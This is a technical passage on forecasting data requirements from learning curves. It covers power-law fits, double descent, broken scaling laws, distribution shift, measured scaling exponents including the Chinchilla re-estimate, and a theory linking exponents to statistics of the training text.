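A target close to the floor makes this worse, because a small error in E is then a large fraction of the permitted excess. On the second curve above, the 6% target permits an excess of one point. If the floor were 5.5% instead of 5%, with A and b unchanged, the permitted excess would be half a point and the project would need about nine times as much data.

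*How Much More Data Do I Need?* (Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) shows on ImageNet that a small error in predicted accuracy can mean a large error in the estimated amount of data needed. The network in the study needed 900,000 images to reach 67% accuracy. The researchers fitted four formulas to results from up to 600,000 images, including a power law with a constant and a curve based on the arctangent function. The formulas' predictions of accuracy at 900,000 images were off by 1 to 6 points, but their estimates of the number of images needed for 67% accuracy were off by 120,000 to 310,000.

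The formula that predicts accuracy best can be the worst for estimating how much data is needed. When the pilot contained a tenth of ImageNet, the arctangent curve's accuracy predictions for larger training sets were typically off by about 3 points, compared with 24 points for the power law. Yet its estimate of the data needed to reach 67% accuracy was about 4.5 million images, five times the number actually needed. The arctangent curve flattens towards a fixed maximum accuracy, so a target close to that maximum appears to require an enormous amount of data. A forecaster setting a data budget should therefore also test the formula's estimates of data size, for example by taking the accuracy measured at a held-out size as the target and checking whether the formula gives back that size.

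### Collecting data in rounds

If more data can be collected later, the first estimate need not be final. Mahmood and colleagues simulated a procedure in which the forecaster estimates the amount of data needed, collects it and retrains the model. If the model misses the target, the forecaster adds the new result to the fit and estimates again. Each round adds a measurement closer to the target, so the next forecast doesn't have to extrapolate as far.

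In most of Mahmood and colleagues' tests, the power law overestimated accuracy and so underestimated the data needed. To compensate, they added a correction factor, the number of points by which the forecaster raises the target before calculating n. They chose the factor by simulating data collection on CIFAR-10 and increasing the factor until the procedure met every target there. They then used the same value for other datasets.

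The table gives the amount of data collected when the power law was used to estimate how much was needed, as a multiple of the true minimum. Each pilot contained a tenth of its dataset. Each figure is the lowest multiple across the targets. The driving task was to map a car's surroundings from its camera images.

| Maximum number of rounds | ImageNet, uncorrected | ImageNet, corrected | Driving, uncorrected | Driving, corrected |
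|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 1.16 | 0.58 | 24.58 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 1.07 | 0.94 | 1.07 |

A multiple below 1 means the project missed its target. The correction prevents this on both tasks, but using it with a single round risks collecting far too much data. On the driving task, the corrected estimate was about 25 times the data needed. With five rounds, using the power law or either of two other optimistic formulas led to collecting between 1.03 and 2.5 times the minimum for every target and dataset tested. Mahmood and colleagues therefore recommend planning for up to five rounds and using the correction.

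When there is time for only one round, one suggestion is to fit several formulas and take the lowest and highest estimates as a range. With eight formulas, the range contained the true requirement more than 80% of the time for image classification. But the range can be too wide to help much. For a task that involved locating objects around a car, the top of the range was on average 27 to 41 times the true requirement.

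These simulations leave out some difficulties of collecting data in practice. Mahmood and colleagues read each round's score off a curve drawn through earlier results instead of retraining the network. They also kept the network and the source of the data the same, whereas a real team might change either between rounds. A new round of collection can also be expensive to organise, particularly if it means sending out a fleet of cars.

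### Pilots with only a few examples per class

Collecting data in rounds can correct an underestimate but not an overestimate, because the project has already paid for the extra data by the time the overestimate is discovered. Overestimates are a particular problem when the pilot is tiny. Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues, in *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements*, studied pilots with as few as one to five images per class, using networks already trained on other images. On log-log axes, the error fell slowly at first, then more steeply, and later followed a straight line. A power law fitted to the slow part can greatly overestimate the data needed.

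On log-log axes, Jain and colleagues' piecewise power law is a quadratic curve followed by a straight line, joined smoothly. The switching point usually lies beyond the pilot, so they trained a separate model to predict it from the learning curves of other datasets. Over 16 image classification datasets, the average error in predicted accuracy fell from 9.2 points with the power law to 5.8 with the piecewise version, a reduction of 37%. Over 10 object detection datasets, the reduction was 33%.

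They also limited how much data each round could collect. The fit gives a standard deviation for the predicted accuracy, and this standard deviation grows as the forecast extends further. Each round can add data only while three standard deviations stay within 5 points. The project then retrains the model and refits the curve before collecting more. In their main illustration, the power law overestimated the data needed by a factor of 12. The piecewise curve reduced this to 1.9, and limiting the first of two rounds reduced it to 1.2.

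Together, the piecewise curve and the limit reduced the average error in the estimated amount of data by 76% for classification and 91% for detection. Those averages exclude datasets on which the power law had overestimated at least tenfold. The limit seems to be the more dependable change. On aircraft photographs, the piecewise curve without a limit overshot by about 70 times the true requirement, compared with 39 times for the power law. With the limit and up to five rounds, the overshoot was about equal to the requirement. On photographs of diseased cassava plants, the limit reduced the overshoot from 89 times the requirement to half the requirement.

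Medical researchers often have to work with small pilots because expert labels are expensive. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) fitted power laws to the performance of chest X-ray classifiers and found that the slope at about 50 labelled images correlated strongly with the performance they eventually reached. It concludes that such small samples can reliably predict performance at larger sizes. But a strong correlation mainly shows that the slope can rank tasks, and forecasts for individual tasks could still be well off. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) describes the accuracy of such extrapolations as variable and cites better results when similar data from outside the project is added to the pilot. This makes the pilot larger without new labels, but the fitted curve then partly describes the outside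 data, which may have a different exponent or floor.

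## Checking for curves that depart from a power law

Even a careful fit gives a wrong forecast if the curve changes shape beyond the largest pilot run. Only some of these changes show signs in the pilot data.

A learning curve is monotone if more data never raises the error. It is convex on ordinary (not logarithmic) axes if each extra example reduces the error by no more than the one before. A power law with a floor is both, so a curve that rises, or drops suddenly after a flat stretch, does not follow one over that range. A curve that is monotone and convex may still not be a power law, because exponential curves have both properties too.

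### How often curves misbehave

*LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) reports learning curves for 28 learners on 265 tabular classification datasets. The training sets start at 16 examples and grow by about 9% per step, with 25 repeats at each size.

The monotonicity test takes the largest rise in average error between any two sizes and compares it with the spread of the repeats. Searching many pairs will always turn up a few rises by chance, so the test divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of pairs. A curve from 16 to 1,024 examples has 49 sizes and 1,176 pairs, so a rise counts only if chance would produce it less than about once in 23,500 tries. The convexity test compares the error at each size with a straight line between the errors at a smaller and a larger size.

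On the 72 most carefully chosen datasets, 11.1% of the curves were not monotone, 10.3% were not convex, and 14.3% failed at least one test. An earlier version of the database had a quarter as many training sizes, and the same tests flagged only 8.1% of its curves. At most 5 percentage points of the 14.3% could be false alarms, but the strict threshold also misses small violations.

A few learners produced most of the curves that failed either test. The table gives the percentage of curves that failed across all 265 datasets, with the inputs unchanged, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, or standardised to mean 0 and variance 1.

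| Learner | Unscaled | Rescaled to 0–1 | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, sigmoid kernel | 58.1 | 55.5 | 42.6 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7 | 37.7 | 37.7 |
| Neural network (multilayer perceptron) | 27.9 | 26.8 | 16.6 |
| Ridge classifier | 17.0 | 4.2 | 17.7 |
| Nearest centroid (picks the class with the closest average) | 7.9 | 21.5 | 13.2 |
| Logistic regression | 5.3 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
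| Random forest (many decision trees) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Scaling helped some learners a lot and made others worse. Across the 72 chosen datasets, standardising lowered the total only from 14.3% to 11.2%.

Some of the peaks in the neural network's learning curves came from how it was trained rather than from the data. Yan and colleagues noticed that these peaks occurred at the same training sizes on different datasets. The software trains on small batches, and when n is not a multiple of the batch size, the last batch can contain only one or a few examples, which disrupts the training. Standardising the inputs removed these peaks.

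About 7% of curves on the chosen datasets "dipped", meaning that the error was significantly higher at the largest training set size than at some smaller one. A dip may be permanent, or it may be the first half of a peak that the dataset was too small to show in full.

### Double descent

Peaks often have a known cause, which Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, isolates in a very simple model. Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. Here the true output is such a sum plus noise of variance σ², the inputs are independent and Gaussian, and the squares of the true weights add up to 1. For large d, the excess squared error is approximately

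(1 − n/d) + σ² n/(d − n) for n below d

σ² d/(n − d) for n above d

With fewer examples than weights, many settings of the weights fit the training set exactly, and gradient descent, the standard training method, finds the one with the smallest weights. More examples reveal more of the true weights, which shrinks the first term. But as n approaches d, fewer settings fit. At n = d only one does, and it must reproduce the noise in every example, which requires very large weights. When n exceeds d, no setting fits exactly, and the noise begins to average out.

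With 1,000 inputs and σ = 0.1, the formulas give:

| Training examples | Excess squared error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 |
| 400 | 0.61 |
| 800 | 0.24 |
| 900 | 0.19 |
| 990 | 1.00 |
| 1,010 | 1.00 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 |
| 2,200 | 0.008 |

A pilot that ended at 900 examples would show only improvement, yet adding 90 more examples would multiply the excess by five. The warning signs in the pilot would be a training error of zero at every size and a slope that kept getting steeper. The apparent exponent is 0.17 between 100 and 200 examples, 0.40 between 200 and 400, and 1.34 between 400 and 800.

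The curve is just as misleading past the peak. Between 1,100 and 2,200 examples, the excess falls twelvefold, which suggests an exponent of 3.6, but the exponent eventually settles at 1. A forecast from a pilot in that range would be far too optimistic.

Yan and colleagues found the same effect in a classifier, linear discriminant analysis, with peaks where n was about equal to the number of inputs. In more flexible models, the number of inputs differs from the number of parameters, and *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020) shows that a noisy task can then produce two separate peaks as n grows.

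The usual way to remove double descent is a ridge penalty, and *What causes the test error?* (2020) proves that the best possible penalty does so in a linear model. This may be why rescaling inputs to 0–1 helped the ridge classifier so much. Smaller inputs need larger weights, so the same default penalty has more effect. *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (2025) proves that, even without a penalty, the expected log-loss of a linear model fitted by maximum likelihood never rises with n when the inputs and noise are Gaussian, but this guarantee rarely covers real data.

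### Curves with several slopes

A curve can fall the whole way and still defeat a forecast if its exponent changes. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for such curves. With one change of slope, or "break", it is

error(n) = E + A n^(−b) (1 + (n/m)^(1/f))^(−cf)

The break comes at about m examples, where the exponent changes from b to b + c. This happens because the last factor is close to 1 well below m and close to (n/m)^(−c) well above it. If b + c is negative, the error rises beyond the break. f sets how gradual the change is. Each further break multiplies the excess by another factor of the same form and adds three parameters.

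This formula can fit peaks, plateaus and sudden drops, which the power law with a floor cannot. It also gave the best extrapolation on 69% of the 72 image tasks that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had used, while their own M4 was best on 14%. On 20 language tasks, it was best on 75%. But the extra parameters can increase the error on difficult curves. On one task with ten labelled images per class, the broken law's typical error was about 20%, against 14% for the plain power law with a floor.

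The formula can fit any smooth curve if it has enough breaks, so Caballero and colleagues suggest choosing the number of breaks by holding out the largest pilot sizes.

No formula will reveal a sharp break that lies beyond the data. Caballero and colleagues trained a small transformer to add four-digit numbers, averaging more than 1,000 runs at each training set size. The curve turned sharply downward at about 415 examples, and they could predict the rest of it only once the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. They then simulated the same curve without noise, as if they had averaged infinitely many runs, and still needed points from 415 examples upwards.

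Suppose a break raises the exponent by 1. If the break is gradual, with f = 1, the formula gives an error at n = m/2 that is already a third lower than the old power law predicts (ignoring the floor). If it is sharp, with f = 0.1, the error at that point is only about 0.01% lower, a difference far too small to measure. Drift in the slope can therefore warn of a gradual break, but it gives almost no notice of a sharp one.

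*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) predicts a distribution over possible curves instead of a single best fit. That distribution still depends on which breaks in the curve the method's designers considered plausible beforehand.

### When the data change

All of these checks use test examples from the same source as the pilot. If the finished system will receive different inputs, the forecast can be wrong even if the curve is perfectly straight.

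Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, trained a network to predict the energy of forming a compound, using a database of about a million materials. They removed every compound containing hydrogen from the training data, then tested the network on hydrogen compounds and on other compounds without hydrogen. As the training set grew from 10,000 to a million, the error on compounds without hydrogen kept falling, but the error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold. With little data, the network's errors on hydrogen compounds had centred on zero, but with more data it consistently overestimated their energies. The network predicted a number rather than a class, but a classifier's error could rise with more data in the same way.

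Most of the 700 or so shifts tested were much less harmful. The harm depended on whether the new materials lay in a region that the training data covered, judged by the network's internal representation of them. When magnesium was left out of the training data, 76% of the magnesium compounds still lay in the covered region and the network predicted those well, whereas 87% of the oxygen compounds fell outside it when oxygen was left out.

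Other fields also have benign shifts. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022) tested a translation model on 14 sets of text from other domains, and the loss on them followed power laws, mostly with similar exponents. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that accuracy on the original distribution and on a shifted one often lie along a single line, which stays the same as the amount of training data changes. Where such a line exists, a forecaster can measure it with existing models and use it to convert a forecast for the original distribution into one for the shifted distribution. But for some shifts the line held only for certain models, or not at all.

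The source of the training data can also change. A hospital that has used all its own records may add records from other hospitals. If it had 1,000 and adds 9,000, nine tenths of the training set describes other hospitals' patients. Shen, Raji and Chen show in *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) that this can lower accuracy at the original hospital. In *When More is Less* (2023), a study of chest X-ray classifiers, every added dataset reduced accuracy for the worst-served group in at least a third of 27 tasks. A pilot that used data from only one hospital would not reveal this effect.

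A model can also perform worse on data from another source even after its learning curve has flattened. In *Development and validation of a patient-level model to predict dementia*, the learning curves had levelled off even on the smallest database, so more records of the same kind would have added little, but performance generally dropped when the models were tested on other databases.

To measure the effect of changes over time, *Drift Happens* (2026) recommends a table of scores in which each row is a model trained on all data up to some date and each column is a period of test data. Scores for periods after the training cut-off show how fast performance decays. Most pilots shuffle all the dates together, which loses this information.

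### Why large networks look better behaved

Still, many large neural networks follow clean power laws over long ranges. Hestness and colleagues found them in several fields. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found them in language models in 2020, including when only the amount of data limited performance, which *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) calls the data-limited regime.

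The two sets of results come from very different procedures. Hestness and colleagues retuned their networks at each size, and Viering and Loog point out that Kaplan's pattern holds only if model size and computing time both grow with the data. Yan and colleagues used the software's default settings throughout. They did not test whether tuning would remove the bad shapes, though it would probably remove some. On the 72 chosen datasets, just standardising the inputs cut the neural network's share of badly shaped curves from 29% to 7%. Large networks can also get worse with more data, as modern deep networks did in earlier experiments that Nakkiran cites.

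Part of the difference may arise because studies of large networks usually test only a few widely spaced training-set sizes. In the linear example, a pilot that started with 100 examples and kept doubling would measure an excess of 0.24 at 800 examples and 0.017 at 1,600, and miss the peak between them. Viering and Loog also complain that many of these studies did not compare the power law with other formulas.

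A power law is therefore a reasonable starting assumption for a well-tuned network whose size grows with its training data and which is tested on data from the same source. The assumption is much weaker for a fixed-size model with default settings trained on a small tabular dataset, especially near the point where the model stops fitting its training set perfectly.

### A checklist

None of these tests can rule out a sharp break beyond the largest run, or a kind of input that nobody has collected yet.

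| Test | What a good result can rule out |
|---|---|
| Measure closely spaced sizes with repeats, and test the largest rise | A sizeable peak or dip within the pilot |
| Record training error, and compare n with the numbers of inputs and parameters | A nearby double-descent peak, if n is well past both numbers and training error is well above zero |
| Repeat any bump with scaled inputs, a retuned penalty and another batch size | A bump caused by the settings, if it survives all three |
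| Drop the smallest sizes one at a time and refit | A gradual break within the pilot or just past it |
| Predict the largest pilot sizes from the smaller ones | A formula that already fails over that distance |
| Plot a separate curve for the newest data and for each outside source | Harm from the kinds of shift already present in the data |
| Check how many expected inputs fall in regions the training data cover | A large share of unfamiliar inputs, though not a change in what the labels mean |

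## Exponents measured in practice, from image classifiers to language models

Learning theory gives reference values of 1/2 and 1 for b, but most exponents that researchers have measured for neural networks on real data are smaller. The measurements also differ in the error measure used, whether the fit includes a floor, and whether the network grows with the data. A forecaster can check a pilot's exponent against a published one only if all three match.

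### The first broad comparison

In 2017, Hestness and colleagues measured learning curves for translation, language modeling, speech recognition and image classification by training on increasingly large samples and resizing the networks as the samples grew. They fitted power laws without an error floor.

| Task | Error measure | Data exponent b | Data multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | Cross-entropy loss | 0.066 | nearly 40,000 |
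| Predicting the next character | Cross-entropy loss | 0.094 | about 1,600 |
| German-to-English translation | Share of tokens wrong | 0.128 | about 225 |
| Speech recognition | Share of characters wrong | 0.299 | 10 |
| ImageNet photographs | Misclassification error | 0.309 | 9 |
| ImageNet photographs | Cross-entropy loss | 0.35 | 7 |
| ImageNet photographs | Top-5 error | 0.488 | 4 |

Even the largest of these exponents is slightly below 1/2, and it belongs to the lenient top-5 measure.

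The gap in exponents between language and the other tasks is probably smaller than it looks, because much of a language model's loss is irreducible and these fits include no constant term for it. If two thirds of the word model's loss were irreducible, its true exponent would be about 0.2.

More data helped only if the network was large enough. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million stopped at about 860 hours, while larger networks kept improving. With ten times the data, the best network needed about four times as many parameters for photographs and five times as many for words. A budget for more data therefore has to include the cost of training a larger network.

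At the largest sample sizes, many results drifted above the fitted line. Hestness and colleagues took this as a sign of poor tuning, and larger batches and learning rates usually closed much of the gap. But a curve approaching its error floor drifts in the same way, so a forecaster should retune before deciding which explanation is right.

### Whether the network changes the exponent

Hestness and colleagues also claimed that a better network design lowers the whole curve but does not change the exponent b. Their three designs for predicting words all had exponents within about 1% of 0.066, though one had a loss about 1.5% higher than another. Two quite different speech networks shared an exponent of 0.299. In character prediction, changing the training algorithm lowered the loss by about 5% but raised the exponent only from 0.094 to 0.095. If the claim held generally, learning curves would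 not cross in the power-law region, and the best design on a small sample would also be the best on a large one.

The data do change the exponent. In *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images*, Beck, Bidinosti and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet to identify nine plant species and found a misclassification exponent of 0.62, twice what Hestness and colleagues had found with a ResNet on ImageNet. They suggest that the plant task is easier because plants of one species look alike, the background is plain blue, and a robot labelled the images with almost no mistakes.

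When Beck and colleagues changed 5% of the training labels at random, the exponent fell to 0.38 for misclassification error and from 0.58 to 0.27 for loss. Part of the drop in the loss exponent may come from fitting a curve with no floor. A network trained on labels that are 95% correct should learn to give the right class a probability of about 95%, which leaves a loss of about 0.05 nats on correctly labelled test images. A missing floor doesn't explain the drop for misclassification error, because the right class is still the most likely one. But the test set had only 900 images, so an error of 1% means nine mistakes, and the right-hand end of the curve is noisy.

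They also found that a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, with all but its last layer frozen, did better on small samples than a network trained from scratch. The network trained from scratch overtook it at about 9,000 images.

Batson and Kahn (2025), in *Scaling laws in jet classification*, tested the claim more widely on a problem from particle physics. A jet is a spray of particles from a collision, and the task is to tell jets that began with a top quark from more ordinary ones. Batson and Kahn trained six classifiers on up to 1.2 million simulated jets, using three descriptions of a jet. The first is a set of 313 numbers that summarise how the jet's energy is spread over different angles. The second is the "transport distance" between two jets, the work needed to rearrange the energy of one into the other. The third is a set of coordinates for each jet that approximate such distances with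 less computation.

| Classifier | Description of the jet | b for loss, no floor |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Transport distance | 0.105 |
| Neural network | Transport coordinates | 0.101 |
| Nearest neighbours | Transport coordinates | 0.078 |
| Neural network | Energy summaries | 0.064 |
| Logistic regression | Energy summaries | 0.063 |
| Nearest neighbours | Energy summaries | 0.037 |

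The ranking of the six classifiers changed five times as the training set grew. Nearest neighbours with the transport distance ranked last at 1,000 jets, but by 30,000 it had passed two others and the gap to a third was narrowing.

These results limit the claim of Hestness and colleagues more than they refute it. Hestness and colleagues compared neural networks given the same inputs, whereas Batson and Kahn also varied the inputs and the kind of learner. On the energy summaries, the neural network and logistic regression had nearly the same exponent although the network's loss was much lower, the pattern Hestness and colleagues described. Nearest neighbours had a smaller exponent than the neural network on both descriptions where they can be compared. Batson and Kahn suggest that a new example can improve a neural network's predictions everywhere, but improves a nearest-neighbour classifier's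 predictions only for similar jets.

The two neural networks' curves began to flatten at large sizes, so Batson and Kahn fitted them again with a floor. The exponent rose from 0.064 to 0.31 for the energy summaries and from 0.101 to 0.19 for the transport coordinates, which reversed their order. Both fits still suggest that the network with transport coordinates will have the lower loss with enough data, because it has the larger exponent in the fit without a floor and the lower floor in the fit with one (0.13 nats, compared with 0.19).

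In *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging*, Vigl, Hartman and colleagues (2026) used a larger collection, with 100 million training jets in ten classes, and included a floor from the start. They estimated a data exponent of 0.22, a model-size exponent of 0.44 and a floor of 0.32 nats. When they varied the number of particles per jet and the amount of information the network received about each particle, the data exponent stayed between 0.21 and 0.26 while the floor changed a lot. This suggests that better measurements of each jet lower the error that would remain with unlimited data, but hardly change how fast the network approaches it.

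That result disagrees with the exponents of 0.31 and 0.19 from Batson and Kahn. For a single design, I would give more weight to the newer result from Vigl and colleagues, because they made their networks large enough to overfit each training set, while Batson and Kahn kept theirs at one size.

The two exponents also fit neither of the simplest explanations based on the data. The dimension theory predicts equal exponents for data and model size, and the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.31 when the model-size exponent is 0.44.

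Returns also depend on what the model has to predict. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026) found only weak gains from scale in models that generate jets, although classifiers had kept improving over many orders of magnitude. It suggests that classifiers keep learning about the rarer kinds of jet, whereas the generator's data consist mostly of ordinary ones. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports that classifiers still fall measurably short of the best possible performance in cases where physicists have calculated it.

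### Hundreds of millions of photographs

Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, trained networks on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million images from JFT-300M, the private Google collection that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues later used. ImageNet, by comparison, has about 1.2 million training images. An algorithm had assigned JFT-300M's labels, and about 20% of them were wrong. The networks were then adapted to other tasks, such as locating objects in photographs. Performance on these tasks rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of JFT-300M images used in training.

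A logarithmic rise cannot continue forever, because the scores have a maximum. Over a thirtyfold range of data, it is hard to distinguish from a power law. An error that starts at 40% and falls with exponent b = 0.1 stays within about half a percentage point of a straight line on a logarithmic data axis. Sun and colleagues caution that they chose their training settings from experience with about a million images, so their results probably understate the value of more data.

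In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) trained networks with 5 million to 2 billion parameters on up to 3 billion images, and found that larger networks gained more from extra images. The smallest network reached the same ImageNet error whatever the size of its training set. A larger one got its error no lower than 27% with 30 million images but reached 19% with more. The largest networks still improved between 1 billion and 3 billion images. A pilot with only the smallest network would have suggested that more images do not reduce error.

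Zhai and colleagues fitted their formula to computing budget rather than data, so it gives no value of b. The formula includes a floor because the largest networks performed worse than a pure power law would predict. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues estimated exponents for the number of images seen. Within each of three families of image networks, the larger network had the larger exponent. This is evidence against the claim that design has no effect on b, but it is not very strong, because exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fitted one of their curves almost equally well.

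### Two exponents for language models

The two best-known data exponents for language models are 0.095 and 0.28, which correspond to data multipliers of about 1,500 and 12. Most of the difference arises because the exponents were fitted with different formulas.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens from web pages. When the model was large enough and they stopped training before it overfitted, the loss followed

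loss = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

This formula has no floor. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in their range, but noted that the loss must flatten eventually.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. This is the Chinchilla study, and its formula is

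loss = E + A D^(−b) + B N^(−β)

The middle term is the loss added by limited training, and the last term is the loss added by having only N parameters. The original fit gave E = 1.69, b = 0.28 and β = 0.34.

The exponent of 0.28 describes only the part of the loss that more data can remove, while 0.095 describes the whole loss. The two formulas still give similar losses in the range both studies covered. The table assumes unlimited model size and includes a later re-estimate of the Chinchilla formula.

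| Training tokens | Kaplan formula | Original Chinchilla fit | Re-estimated Chinchilla fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 2.42 | 2.40 | 2.41 |
| 23 billion | 2.09 | 2.15 | 2.16 |
| 1.4 trillion | 1.41 | 1.84 | 1.89 |
| 14 trillion | 1.14 | 1.77 | 1.85 |

Between 5 billion and 23 billion tokens, a power law fitted to either Chinchilla curve without subtracting the floor has an exponent of about 0.07, which is slightly below Kaplan's 0.095 rather than three times as large. The forecasts diverge only on larger datasets, where the formula without a floor soon predicts losses below Chinchilla's estimated floor. The losses are only roughly comparable because the two studies used different text.

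D also means different things in the two studies. Kaplan and colleagues could train on a small dataset several times, so D counts distinct tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used each token at most once, so D also measures the length of training. Their exponent therefore combines the benefits of new text and more training steps.

Other fits with a floor also gave larger exponents. For language models, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found exponents close to 1/3 with a floor and much smaller ones without it. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) fitted loss against computing budget with a floor and found an exponent of about 0.1, twice the value Kaplan and colleagues had reported without one.

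### The re-estimate of Chinchilla

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked the Chinchilla fit. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered the results of 245 runs from a published figure by reading each point's position and converting its colour into a loss. They excluded five runs with unusually high losses and very little data for their model size, then fitted the same formula to the other 240. This fit raised the estimated data exponent from 0.28 to 0.37 and the floor from 1.69 to 1.82.

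The original fit was wrong because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the fitting errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped too early. This also explains their implausibly narrow confidence intervals, which Besiroglu and colleagues calculated would have required about 600,000 training runs. Rounding the exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 introduced a further error, inflating the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

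The larger exponent does not mean that more data will help more, because it comes with a higher floor. At 1.4 trillion tokens, the amount used to train Chinchilla, additional data could remove at most 0.14 nats of loss under the original fit and only 0.075 under the re-estimate.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) repeated the re-estimate with three ways of counting a model's parameters, and none of the five fitted values changed significantly. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) fitted the formula to runs with far more tokens per parameter than usual and found that it could not describe small and large models together. None of these fits explains why b has the value it does, though *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* proposes a way to predict it from the training text.

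### Why runs at one ratio are not enough

After Chinchilla, many developers trained every model in a series with the same number of tokens per parameter, often about 20. This is a sensible way to allocate compute, but Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) show in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* that it is a poor way to measure the return to data.

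If D is always k times N, the Chinchilla formula becomes

loss = E + A k^(−b) N^(−b) + B N^(−β)

When b and β are equal, the last two terms merge into a single power of N. The runs then determine the sum of the two coefficients but not their individual values.

If both exponents are 0.35, one fit might attribute half of the excess loss to limited data and another only a tenth, while both predict exactly the same loss for every run in the pilot series. The pilot therefore can't be used to tell which fit is right. Training the same models on ten times as much data would reduce the excess loss by 28% according to the first fit and by 6% according to the second.

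Real exponents are rarely identical, but they are often close, and a small gap makes the fit very sensitive to noise. The condition number, a standard measure of this sensitivity, grows as the inverse square of the gap. A single-ratio series can still forecast the performance of a larger model trained at the same ratio, but it is unreliable for predicting how more data would affect a given model.

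Kricheli and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the training runs used to fit scaling laws. They trained language models of 5 million to 77 million parameters on five collections of text. One design used 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other crossed 10 model sizes with 12 dataset sizes, so the ratio ranged from below 1 to about 55. They fitted four scaling formulas to the runs from each design and predicted the losses of the same held-out runs. The crossed design predicted better in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons, and its typical error was about a third lower.

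The 1,500 comparisons are not independent, because they repeat 50 combinations of text, formula and training stage with different random starts for the fitting program. The crossed design still had the lower average error in 49 of the 50 combinations. Its advantage was smaller when Kricheli and colleagues matched the number of runs and kept only fixed-ratio designs that failed their test for sufficient spread. Under these conditions, the crossed design did better in 68.5% of comparisons with the Chinchilla formula, and the two designs were about even on two specialised collections of text. On ten public sets of training runs, many with larger models, varied designs did better in only half of the comparisons. The algebra applies at any scale, but it is still uncertain how much a varied design improves forecasts for large models.

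Many published exponents may have this weakness. Kricheli and colleagues checked 24 published designs and found that 13 had too little spread in their ratios of tokens to parameters, including three with only one ratio. The Chinchilla runs easily passed their test, with ratios from 0.04 to 341. For a new pilot, the researchers recommend two widely separated ratios, with runs divided equally between them and model sizes spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. Twenty runs split equally between ratios of 20 and 400 tokens per parameter would pass.

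A varied design also lets researchers test the formula itself. The Chinchilla formula assumes that extra data remove the same number of nats from a small model as from a large one. *Skaling* (2026) drops that assumption by letting the effects of data and model size interact, as in an earlier joint formula from Kaplan and colleagues. On a large grid of language-model runs, this more than halved the error in extrapolating to more data. Fitting only an L-shaped part of the grid, rather than all of it, quadrupled the Chinchilla formula's error on the most distant runs, while the new formula's error stayed low.

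## Predicting a language model's exponent from its training text

Fitting an exponent requires training a series of models. In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues instead calculate the exponent b for a language model from two statistics of its training text. Their theory covers the data-limited regime. Its central idea is that more text helps mainly by letting a model use tokens further back.

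### Two statistics of a text

The first statistic describes how much context helps. A perfect predictor that sees only the previous n tokens has an average loss of H_n, the conditional entropy of the next token. As n grows, H_n falls towards a floor, H_∞. The theory assumes that it does so as a power law:

H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

The German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg proposed a rule of this kind in 1990, using Claude Shannon's data on the predictability of English. He hypothesized that the information in a passage of t tokens has one part proportional to t and another that grows as t^η, with η between 0 and 1. The uncertainty about the next token then falls towards its floor as t^(η−1), so γ = 1 − η. Hilberg estimated η as 0.5 from passages of at most 100 characters, but later work with compression programs gave about 0.8.

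The second statistic is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance. For every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, Cagnetta and colleagues count how often the second occurs n places after the first, and subtract the frequency expected if the two positions were independent. The largest singular value of the resulting matrix measures the strongest correlation at distance n, and it falls roughly as n^(−β). This β is unrelated to the model-size exponent in the Chinchilla formula.

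### From distance to loss

The exponent follows in three steps:

1. Frequencies counted in D tokens have random errors of order D^(−1/2). A correlation of size n^(−β) is lost in this noise unless it is larger than about D^(−1/2).
2. Setting the two equal gives the greatest distance at which correlations are detectable, n* ∝ D^(1/(2β)). Cagnetta and colleagues call this the prediction horizon.
3. A model that makes full use of the tokens within the horizon, and no use of those beyond it, has a loss of H_n at n = n*. Its excess loss is therefore proportional to (n*)^(−γ), which is D^(−γ/(2β)).

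The data exponent is therefore

b = γ/(2β)
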